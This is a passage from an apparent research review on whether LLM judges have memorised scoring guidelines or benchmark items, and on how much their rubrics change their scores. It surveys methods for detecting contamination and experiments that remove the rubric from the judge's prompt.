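Popularity also doesn't help a model learn every part of a guideline equally well. Articles about Google's manual mostly discuss its main ideas, such as experience and trust, so a model may learn these well but miss a ruling on an unusual type of page. Wei and colleagues found that a model could memorise one fact about a person from a planted biography but not another from the same text.

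The planted documents also had advantages over a guideline on the web. Assuming about 500 words a page, Jose and Stastny's set is as long as about 1,600 copies of Google's manual. They note that Slocum and colleagues succeeded with as few as 5 million tokens, the length of about 40 copies, but those documents came at the end of training and all supported one fact. A guideline in a pretraining corpus is mixed in with trillions of other tokens and is followed by post-training.

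Planted labels have different effects from planted descriptions. Including a single copy of a test question and its answer in the training data raised the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' models on three benchmarks. With a few small exceptions, the models did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. So a few leaked labels can help a judge with those items without teaching it the rule behind them.

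Deliberate training on many labels can teach a model at least part of the rule behind them. *PhyRubric* (2026) describes a model trained to judge generated videos. Its training scores were based on detailed rubrics, but the only text it received was each video's caption. Adding the rubric to its input and retraining it improved the correlation of its scores by only 0.06 and 0.05 on the two qualities it rated. Such a judge may appear to follow a guideline that was never in its training data.

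### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that planted a scoring guideline in a model's training data and then tested the model as a judge, although the methods for doing so already exist.

Researchers would first invent a relevance scale with a name that appears nowhere on the web, and write two versions that differ in one rule. Under version A, a passage that answers the query without naming a source gets at most a 1. Under version B, naming a source doesn't affect the grade. They would then train one model on documents about version A, an identical model on documents about version B, and a control model on documents that mention the scale but give no rules. The documents could not include graded passages, because the models might then learn from the labels.

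To find out which conditions matter, the researchers would repeat the training with one document, with several hundred copies of it, and with several hundred articles that explain the scale in different words. Berglund and colleagues' findings suggest the varied articles would have the largest effect. All the models would then go through ordinary post-training, because people use chat models as judges and post-training might remove the effect.

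For the test, human assessors would grade new passages under both versions, and the researchers would keep only those on which the two grades differ. They would then calculate:

effect = share graded by A's rule after training on A − share graded by A's rule after training on B

If the first model followed A's rule on 58% of the passages and the second on 41%, the effect would be 17 percentage points. With 400 passages, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, much smaller than the effect. The researchers would also need several training runs per version, because results can vary between runs.

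The prompt would also vary. One prompt would give only the scale's name, another would ask for a relevance grade without naming the scale, and another would contain the full rules. If an effect appeared with the name alone but vanished with the full rules, the model would be using the remembered guideline to fill gaps in its instructions, and researchers could avoid the problem by writing complete rubrics. If the model trained on version A kept applying A's rule when the prompt contained version B, a complete rubric would not be enough.

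## How can one test whether a model has memorised a guideline or a test item?

Few people who use a commercial judge can search its training data. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed its training set. Some tests that work without the training data need only the model's output text. Others need the probability the model assigns to each token, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model but commercial services often withhold.

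### Continuation probes

A continuation probe tests whether a text is extractable from a model. Carlini and colleagues use the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of the first four words. A researcher could likewise give a judge the opening of a rule in Google's rating manual, ask for the rest, and measure how closely the answer matches the original.

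Carlini and colleagues knew what their models had trained on. A researcher testing a commercial judge has to infer this from how closely the output matches the text, but models can also reproduce text they have never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. When asked to repeat passages, the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct copied 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 other passages at the same rate. A published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence has a similar flaw. It made Llama 2 13B output a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

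Their remedy is to run the same probe on comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. It did the same for about 1.84% of the unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

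Asking a model to complete a guideline can produce false positives because guidelines have formulaic wording. Many models could finish a sentence that begins "Assign this grade if the passage does not" without having trained on any particular guideline. It is safer to ask for a long continuation, preferably of a passage with unusual wording.

How much memorised text a test reveals also depends on the prompt, so a test that uses only one prompt can miss most of it. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the early model GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but produced 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159".

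### Prompts that name the source

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) use a dataset's name as a cue in *Time Travel in LLMs*. In their guided prompt, they name the dataset and the split (training, validation or test), give the beginning of an item with its label, and tell the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. In a general prompt, they ask for a completion without naming the dataset.

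One example comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests what pronouns refer to. In the first sentence, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and "it" waits at the top. With the guided prompt, GPT-4 completed the pair with "The cat waited at the top", the exact wording in the dataset. With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

To assess a whole split, Golchin and Surdeanu sample ten items and apply one of two rules. Under the first, the split counts as contaminated if the completions overlap with the originals significantly more under the guided prompt than under the general one. Under the second, GPT-4 compares the guided completions with the originals, and the split counts as contaminated if there is at least one exact match or two near-exact ones. The second rule worked better, agreeing with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases across seven datasets and two models.

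However, the experts judged the model's completions without access to its training data. Their agreement with GPT-4 shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match, but it is harder to show that a match proves contamination. A more direct check was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on three datasets and then run the test, which found exact copies from all three.

The WNLI example is also ambiguous. The second sentence only replaces the pronoun with a noun, a pattern that a model could learn from a description of WNLI or from other items in it. Naming the dataset may lead the model to use this pattern. The match would then be evidence of something closer to guideline contamination than to a memorised item. The completion is also only six words long, about as short as those for which Cooper and colleagues found many false positives.

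Guided prompts can also miss contamination. Fu and colleagues point out that these prompts fail if the items were separated from the dataset's name in training. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), models had to supply a hidden answer option, but most scores were too low and too similar to tell which models were contaminated.

### An audit of essay-scoring judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a continuation probe on models used as judges. The study compares how 12 models from four providers score student essays from two public collections. One contains Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the other, ASAP, contains English essays that have been public since 2012. If the judges had trained on these essays, their agreement with the human scores could be too high.

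For the audit, Sunkavalli took 50 essays from each collection, gave each judge the first 150 words of every essay and had it continue the text. The essays had to be at least 220 words long so that enough of the original remained for comparison. Sunkavalli measured overlap by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If an essay ends "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on a mat", the longest common subsequence is "the cat on mat", or four words out of six.

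Some overlap occurs by chance, so the judges also continued synthetic control essays, which a model had written after every judge's training had ended. Sunkavalli flagged a judge on a collection if its overlap with the real essays was more than three standard deviations above its average overlap with the controls. For example, if the controls had an average overlap of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold would be 0.26. A provider had withdrawn one of the 12 judges by then. The remaining 11 judges and two collections made 22 pairs, and none exceeded the threshold.

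Sunkavalli found no detectable verbatim memorisation, but calls continuation probes weak detectors and does not treat the result as proof that the judges were uncontaminated. That caution seems right, because if a judge had memorised 1% of a collection, a random sample of 50 essays would miss all the memorised ones about 60% of the time. The audit also used only one prompt per essay. The controls may have made memorisation harder to detect, since a model can probably predict another model's prose more easily than a student's.

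The audit tested whether the judges had memorised the essays, but not whether they had memorised the rubrics. The Portuguese prompt contained ENEM's five official scoring criteria, and the English prompts condensed ASAP's official scoring materials. The judges could have memorised these documents, or the human scores, and still passed. Sunkavalli tested for raw text contamination, the type of contamination with the least bearing on whether a judge follows its prompt.

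### Token probabilities and Min-K%

Always choosing the most probable next token gives a yes-or-no result, and one unexpected word can turn a yes into a no. A researcher who has the token probabilities can instead calculate how probable the original text is, even if the model would never output it:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here p is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the original continuation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a test based on such probabilities should miss fewer memorised texts.

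But a text may be probable just because it is simple. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to get around this by ignoring the easy tokens. The assumption is that an unseen text will contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities, such as an unusual name or number, and that a text from the training data will contain fewer of them. The researcher calculates the log probability of every token, keeps the K% of tokens with the lowest values, and averages those:

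Min-K%(x) = (1 / |E|) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

E is the set of least probable tokens, and |E| is the number of tokens in it. For a rule of 20 tokens with K set to 20, E contains four tokens. If their log probabilities are −6, −5, −3 and −2, the score is their average, −4. A score above some threshold counts as evidence that the model trained on the text.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because normal scores differ between models and between kinds of text. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) sets the scale by comparing a benchmark's perplexity with two baselines, one from memorised text and one from clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a memorised text has a low value. The memorised baseline would be useful in any test of a guideline, because a negative result is uninformative if the test cannot distinguish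 a famous speech from a text written last week.

### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test based on how examples in the prompt affect a model's predictions, called Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC. If a model has not trained on a dataset, one item from it gives the model information about the style and vocabulary of the rest, which makes the next item easier to predict. A model that trained on the dataset already has this information, and the extra item may even disrupt its recall.

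The researcher first calculates the average log probability of an item x on its own. Then the researcher puts another item from the same dataset in front of x and calculates the average for x again. The change is Δ(x). After doing this for every item, the researcher calculates

CoDeC score = items with Δ(x) < 0 / all items

If the extra context makes 870 out of 1,000 items less probable, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as unclear. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

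CoDeC was tested on 13 models with known training data, using datasets from that data and others that appeared later. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 50% for guessing. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one.

But the seen datasets included Wikipedia and computer code, while the unseen ones included recent maths problems and a log of the team's internal chat, so some of the separation could reflect the type of text. A fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. When Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on individual datasets, including ones the models had not seen before, the scores consistently rose above 90%.

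A high CoDeC score does not prove that a particular dataset was in the training data, because training on reworded or closely related text also raises the score. The method also failed completely on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because heavy tuning for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. Many judges are chat models with similar tuning, so before relying on CoDeC for one of them, a researcher should confirm that it gives a low score on text the model cannot have seen.

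### How reliable are these tests?

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. They tested three: that a model assigns higher probabilities to texts it trained on, that it can reproduce their tokens, and that its predictions of what comes next in them are more certain. They tried to classify individual texts, whereas Zawalski and colleagues classified whole datasets. They drew the seen and unseen texts from the same sources, usually 1,000 of each.

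On text from pretraining, all the tests performed close to random guessing. In the results that Fu and colleagues highlight for the open models Pythia and OLMo 2, the average AUC ranged from 49% to 53%. They suspect that models learn the general patterns of their pretraining data more than they memorise individual texts. Results on fine-tuning data were mixed, ranging from near guessing to an AUC of 99.4% for perplexity on one medical dataset.

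When the seen texts came from one source and the unseen texts from another, the results depended mostly on which source was easier to predict. Someone who compares Google's manual with recent news articles could make the same mistake and measure how manuals differ from news instead of whether the model has memorised the manual.

Mathis's TU Wien thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (2025), reports a similar result for mathematics. Mathis collected 100 problems with solutions, half from a web corpus on which four open models had trained and half from sources outside it. Min-K% did best, with 56% of its classifications correct across the four models, but no method was significantly better than guessing. Because the final test had only 120 classifications, Min-K%'s true accuracy could be as high as 64%, but even that would be too unreliable to judge a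 single item. Mathis suggests that earlier studies succeeded because they looked for whole books or for material that researchers had added by fine-tuning.

Later training can also hide evidence of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that ten detection methods became less accurate after a short period of reinforcement learning.

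Cooper and colleagues defend these tests, arguing that a negative result for one procedure does not discredit another that has a properly calibrated threshold. They also suggest that when models complete texts supposedly absent from their training data, as some sceptics had observed, the data may have contained near-copies of those texts. Zawalski and colleagues accept that classifying single texts is inherently hard, so they combine many weak signals from one dataset.

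The number of copies in the training data also matters. Mathis was looking for problems that appeared incidentally in a very large corpus, whereas Google's manual is online in several editions. A test for a famous guideline could therefore succeed despite the poor results for single items, which are a better guide to how a test would perform on an obscure guideline, such as OHSU's genomics instructions.

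### From a dataset to one document

A guideline is one document, so a researcher cannot average over thousands of separate items. The closest substitute is to cut the guideline into pieces, as Zawalski and colleagues did when they divided books into 600-character chunks, but this works for only some guidelines.

| Test | Access needed | Google's 182-page manual | TREC's four-grade passage scale |
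|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probe | Text output | Hundreds of passages to continue | Four short definitions that are partly guessable |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | One score per passage, to compare with newer text | Too few tokens for a dependable score |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | About 900 chunks | One chunk, so no score |

The political-science codebooks that Halterman and Keith collected would yield only about 6 to 40 chunks, too few for CoDeC. Long guidelines often repeat tables and set phrases, and Zawalski and colleagues warn that near-identical chunks produce low scores whether or not the model has seen them. The researcher should therefore remove the repetitions first. Changes in formatting also lower the score, which is a reason to clean up text taken from a PDF.

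Cooper and colleagues designed a test for single documents. They slide a window along a whole book and, at each position, calculate the probability the model assigns to 50 tokens given the 50 before them. They do the same with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They use the highest probability in the newer book as a threshold and measure the share of the older book that lies in passages above it.

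With Llama 3.1 70B, this share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% for *The Hunger Games*. It was practically zero for a third novel, *Killer Instinct*, even though that book was also in the training data. A researcher could apply the method to a long guideline in an open-weight judge, replacing the newer book with a more recent guideline.

### Questions whose answers cannot be inferred

A researcher who doesn't have the judge's token probabilities can instead ask it questions about the document. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this with 21 models and four psychological questionnaires. Like guidelines, these questionnaires are widely published and have fixed scoring rules.

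Han and colleagues gave models the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked for the item's wording. They used embeddings to measure how similar each answer was to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. The models averaged 0.31, which was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait that the item measures (0.32). GPT-5 scored 0.56. In another task, Han and colleagues hid the most informative word of each item. The models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

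The models matched items with traits almost perfectly, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.94. Han and colleagues count this as a sign of contamination, because random guessing among five traits would score only 0.2. But anyone who has never seen the questionnaire could work out that an item about being reserved measures extraversion. The task shows that the models can interpret the items, which they could do with only a general concept of each trait.

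Questions about a guideline have the same weakness if a model can answer them with common sense. Most models would guess that Google wants medical pages to come from experts. It is more informative to ask for details that could easily have been different, such as a section number, the business in a worked example, or the exact name of a rating level. TREC's passage scale has few such details. One is the lowest grade that counts as relevant, but a four-point scale can be divided in only three places, so a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

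With 20 questions and four equally plausible options each, a guesser would get five right on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. In practice some wrong options are less plausible than others, so the researcher should give the questions to people who have not read the guideline, or to a model that predates it, and use their score as the baseline.

The order of examples is another arbitrary detail that a model may memorise. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test that compares the probability a model assigns to a dataset in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. An uncontaminated model should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability. Shuffling the sections of a guideline would lower its probability under any model, because the sections follow a logical order. But many guidelines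 contain lists of parallel examples, which a researcher could shuffle without making the text less coherent.

### Comparing two editions

A guideline's earlier edition is an unusually good control for the current one, because the author, subject and format are the same. No one seems to have published such a test, but token probabilities would be enough to run one.

The researcher would collect rules that have different wording in the two editions. For each rule, the researcher would calculate how much more probable the new wording is than the old one in the judge, M, after the same preceding text. The new wording may simply be shorter or plainer, which would make it more probable in any model. To correct for this, the researcher would subtract the same difference in a reference model, R, whose training ended between the two editions:

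shift = [log P_M(new) − log P_M(old)] − [log P_R(new) − log P_R(old)]

Suppose the judge assigns a log probability of −40 to the new wording and −55 to the old, a difference of 15, while the reference model assigns −60 and −50, a difference of −10. The shift towards the new wording is then 25. One rule proves little, because the two models differ in other ways. If 16 out of 20 changed rules shifted towards the new edition, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 throws only about 0.6% of the time. A stronger judge might favour plainer wording in general, so it would help to repeat the comparison on a guideline that changed after both models' cutoffs.

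Google's simplification of the Needs Met definitions in November 2023 would suit this test, with a reference model whose training ended earlier that year. A positive result would show that the judge had learned the new definitions, but not that it had forgotten the old ones, since a model may well have memorised both.

If a researcher has only one edition of a guideline, comparing the probability of its published rules with that of rewritten versions can wrongly suggest memorisation. Fu and colleagues explain that replacement words are often rarer than the originals, so a model can assign the published text a higher probability without ever having seen it.

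If a judge returns only text, the researcher can prompt it with a passage that both editions share, stopping where they diverge, and see which edition the continuation follows. This test is less sensitive, but a long match with wording found in only one edition would identify the version the judge has memorised.

### Control guidelines written after the cutoff

A guideline published after the judge's training cutoff shows what scores to expect for a document the judge has never seen. Several such guidelines are better than one. If the researcher gives each document a single score, such as its average Min-K% value, Cooper and colleagues' formula turns the comparison into a p-value:

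p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

N is the number of controls. If there are 19 controls and all score below the guideline under test, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With fewer controls, p cannot reach the conventional 5% level, however high the guideline scores. The calculation also assumes that the controls are the same kind of document as the guideline. Nineteen recent guidelines for rating web pages in English may not exist, and recipes or legal contracts would not be adequate replacements. When no close match is available, Cooper and colleagues recommend using a looser one and qualifying the claim.

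A newer text used as a control can contain old text. The newer novel that Cooper and colleagues paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had very probably seen, so they had to remove the quoted passages before setting the threshold. New guidelines contain text reused from old ones at least as freely. Only the new sentences in Google's September 2025 edition can serve as a control, and there may be too few of them for a fair comparison.

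Researchers can also write a control guideline and keep it offline, but once they send it to a commercial service, the provider's next model may be trained on it.

### What a result means

A long, exact continuation that scores far above good controls is evidence that the text was in the training data, provided that the prompt did not contain the text and the judge had no search tool. The text may have come from a blog or someone else's judge prompt rather than the official document, but the judge was still exposed to the rule. Exposure does not mean that the judge uses the rule when it grades, and memorising texts turns out not to predict how accurately a model annotates them.

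A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a model may not reproduce a text it has seen. Models train on far more text than they memorise, as the practically zero result for *Killer Instinct* illustrates. They also memorise more than they readily output. Although 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* showed signs of memorisation, only 12.3% was in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts. At the highest of Cooper and colleagues' thresholds, a probability of 10⁻²¹, a researcher would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a passage with that probability at least once. Golchin and Surdeanu note that providers' safety filters can also stop commercial models from reproducing copyrighted material, whether or not they have memorised it.

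Guidelines also call for caution because a model can learn to act on a description from paraphrases of it, as in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. A judge that learned Google's rules from hundreds of marketing articles might apply them yet be unable to continue a sentence of the manual. Questions about the content are more likely than continuation probes to detect such learning, but the articles may leave out the arbitrary details that make these questions informative.

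## How much do the written instructions change a judge's scores?

A judge that has already learned what a good summary looks like, from a guideline or anywhere else, may not need the rubric in its prompt. Researchers have tested this by deleting the rubric and having the judge score the same texts again. If its scores agree with people's scores as well as they did before, the rubric was not the source of the agreement. The tests have covered summaries, stories, essays, trivia answers and translations, and the results depend heavily on what the judge had to assess.

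### Taking the rubric away

The broadest test is in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025). It used eight public datasets with human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), summaries of reviews (OpinSummEval), summaries that follow a specific instruction (InstruSum), conversations (TopicalChat), two sets of stories (Hanna and TheNextChapter), step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe) and answers to knowledge and problem-solving questions (Flask). Together these have 34 criteria, which the researchers sorted into four groups: content (how a text reads), engagement (how it affects the reader), integrity (whether it is logical and correct) and relevance (whether it fits the task).

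They scored the texts in four settings:

1. Perplexity. The model gets no prompt, and the researchers calculate how well it predicts the text.
2. Generic prompt. The judge rates the text's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
3. Criterion's name. The prompt adds a word such as "Logicality", without a definition.
4. Full rubric. The prompt adds a definition and a description of each score, taken from the dataset's own annotation guidelines. For logicality, a story "full of absurd things" gets a 1 and one that fully complies with common sense gets a 5.

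No prompt included a reference answer. The judge scored each text 20 times, and the researchers used the average. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the criteria.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
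| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but defining it added only 0.001. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 from the definitions, while Phi-3 did worse with them. The study gives no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences may be noise.

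The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Across all judges, the full rubric raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on TheNextChapter, from 0.262 to 0.318 on Hanna and from 0.349 to 0.392 on Roscoe. On TopicalChat it stayed at 0.426. The correlation for individual criteria varied too. For fluency, it stayed at about 0.31 whatever the prompt contained. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.749 with the name alone to 0.928 with the full rubric, but for insightfulness it fell from 0.444 to 0.339.

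### Agreement without any prompt

Perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings on content criteria, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. On readability, the correlation was 0.731 for perplexity and 0.341 for judges given the full rubric. On fluency, the correlations were 0.430 and 0.312, respectively.

Perplexity is high when a sentence is clumsy or ungrammatical, because the model does not expect its words, and lower when the sentence resembles the edited prose that makes up much of the training data. It can therefore help predict how people will rate a text's fluency, even if the model has not been told what to assess. Perplexity was much less useful when raters had to compare the text with something else. For groundedness, which depends on the facts supplied for a conversation, its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.108 in the four open models listed.

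The average of 0.51 calls for some caution because it appears to include a correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness, which Murugadoss and colleagues attribute to the tuning that stops models from writing harmful text. A perfect correlation is hard to believe for more than a handful of texts, and with only two, any measure would correlate perfectly, positively or negatively. The researchers also had no perplexity scores for the two GPT models, so the two averages may not cover the same judges.

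Memorisation also lowers perplexity, but it isn't an obvious explanation here. The datasets contain both good and bad texts, so a model trained on them would predict both more easily. The result also doesn't show that a prompted judge works from perplexity. If it did, its fluency scores would probably match human ratings about as well as perplexity does, but they matched less closely.

### What "prior knowledge" could mean

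Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo's prior knowledge of evaluation already agrees well with human judgement. "Prior knowledge" could mean general reading ability, tendencies learned from tuning on human preferences, remembered ratings, or remembered guidelines. If the model remembers the guidelines, the word "Logicality" could be enough for it to recall the missing definition. Papers on all eight datasets had appeared by the end of 2023, and the study used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the model could have been trained on most of this material.

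The judge is unlikely to have recalled the ratings wholesale, because its correlation with them would then be near 1 instead of 0.469. General competence and guideline contamination are harder to tell apart, because every pattern in the results fits both. Small models gained most from the full rubric, which could mean that large models understand the criteria better or that they have memorised more guidelines. The rubric also helped with stories, whose criteria include surprise and empathy. A general idea of quality is a poor guide to those criteria, but their guidelines have probably also spread less widely than SummEval's, so either could explain the gain.

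A removal test can rule out memorised guidelines or ratings only if it uses material the judge has never seen. Two other studies come closer to meeting this condition.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave models the reference answers to trivia questions and had them mark other answers as correct or incorrect. They tested four prompts. Two only asked for a verdict (45 and 58 tokens), the third added guidelines (245 tokens), and the fourth added both guidelines and examples (301 tokens). The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with people almost as well under the shortest prompts as under the longest. The weaker judges got worse as the guidelines grew, perhaps because they could not follow so many instructions at once.

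The researchers adapted these guidelines from the ones they gave their own annotators, so the judges are unlikely to have memorised them. The best judges evidently already had a suitable standard for correct answers, but it failed in borderline cases, which are the ones people write guidelines for. When an answer was wrong because it was incomplete, such as "Edward" for Edward VI, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it only 33.9% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23.3%.

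Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, repeated the comparison with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They had another model write new sentences and paid people to rate 501 of them for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on a seven-point scale. The judges almost certainly had not trained on these ratings. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. The longest described every point on the scale and added general principles, a reasoning procedure and many rated examples.

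The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For sentiment, alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 under every prompt. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. Most of that gain came from the version of the scale that ran from −3 to 3. Judges rated toxicity too high on that version, probably because they took 0 to mean neutral instead of halfway up the scale, and the longer prompts corrected this.

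Remembered labels cannot explain such close agreement, because the sentences were new. The agreement most likely comes from an internalised concept of sentiment and toxicity, although a judge might also draw on the many public guidelines for labelling toxic text. The longer prompts did help judges interpret a score of 0, because its meaning is an arbitrary convention of the scale and cannot be worked out from a general idea of toxicity.

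### When the judge cannot guess the criteria

Deleting the criteria harms a judge's scoring more when they are specific to one item. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed the criteria, the reference answer, or both from BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks such as reasoning and tool use in which people wrote separate criteria for each item.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
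|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

For GPT-4o, removing the criteria lowered the correlation with human scores by 0.075 when the prompt included a reference answer and by 0.151 when it did not. A reference answer is an example of a top-scoring response, so the judge can partly infer the criteria from it. A test that removes the criteria but keeps the reference answer will therefore underestimate how much the judge depends on its instructions.

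Describing only scores 1 and 5 in the rubric gave correlations at least as high as describing all five scores. Researchers who deleted only the middle descriptions might have wrongly concluded that the whole rubric was unnecessary.

These results plausibly differ from Murugadoss and colleagues' because "fluency" means much the same in every dataset, while a general idea of quality doesn't include the requirements for a particular task. BiGGen Bench also came out in 2024, probably too late for either judge to have trained on it. A judge without the criteria therefore had neither a familiar concept nor a remembered guideline to use, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either.

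In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge scoring software patches using model-written draft rubrics agreed with human raters at a kappa of only 0.38. People then corrected mistakes in the rubrics and removed unnecessary requirements, which raised the judge's precision from 0.60 to 0.65.

Essay scoring falls between these cases. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays by learners of English, using the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B all agreed better with expert ratings when they had a rubric. The full rubric was never more than 0.01 better than the summary, on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts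 with each increase in detail, because it gave higher and higher scores.

Some of the rubric's benefit may have come from learning where to place scores. Yoshida converted the judges' scores to three levels, with 3 counting as medium. A judge without a rubric could rank the essays well but still agree less with the experts because it gave a 3 to essays they considered good.

Even the complete rubric may omit something the human raters knew. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges came closest to people when a score description pointed to something visible in the text, and were further from them when its meaning depended on a habit of the annotators or on the population the texts came from. For example, a judge that compares a language learner's essay with all English prose may rate it as mediocre even if it is good for a learner. The study lists priors shared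 through training, literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid top scores as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

### Giving the judge only the name of a standard

If a judge has memorised a public guideline, giving it the guideline's name might work almost as well as giving it the text. Translation is a good place to test this because many evaluators use the same public standard, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). MQM annotators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity.

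Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, first asked models five questions about MQM and graded each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored 20 out of 25. They then told it to find up to five errors in English translations of Chinese sentences, using "the MQM annotation scheme". The prompt listed the main error types, such as accuracy, fluency and style, and two severity levels, without defining any of them. They calculated a quality score for each sentence by counting 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

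With this prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.485 with the human scores. Adding explanations of the error types, two examples and a five-point severity scale raised the correlation only to 0.492. It reached 0.504 when the researchers also discarded the mildest errors.

The individual annotations changed more. On F1, which runs from 0 to 1, agreement on error types rose from 0.26 to 0.37 and agreement on severity from 0.51 to 0.65. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o marked about twice as many errors per sentence as the human annotators (3.29 compared with 1.59) and never labelled an error as an omission, a subtype that the prompt did not list. It began to label omissions once the prompt included an example. The scheme's name and a list of categories were nearly enough to reproduce the overall scores, but not the scheme's finer distinctions.

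It is unclear how much the name "MQM" contributed. GPT-4o could describe MQM, but a model that had never encountered the standard might still recognise a bad translation. The study lacked a control that used the same prompt without the name, or with an invented one. If the real name produced annotations closer to the official scheme than the invented name did, that would be evidence that the model remembered the guideline. The researchers also acknowledge that the test translations may have been in the models' training data.

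More detailed MQM instructions are not always better. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied how many error subtypes the prompt described to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With more descriptions, the models found more of the real errors but also marked more correct words as wrong. These two effects could cancel out and leave a summary statistic almost unchanged.

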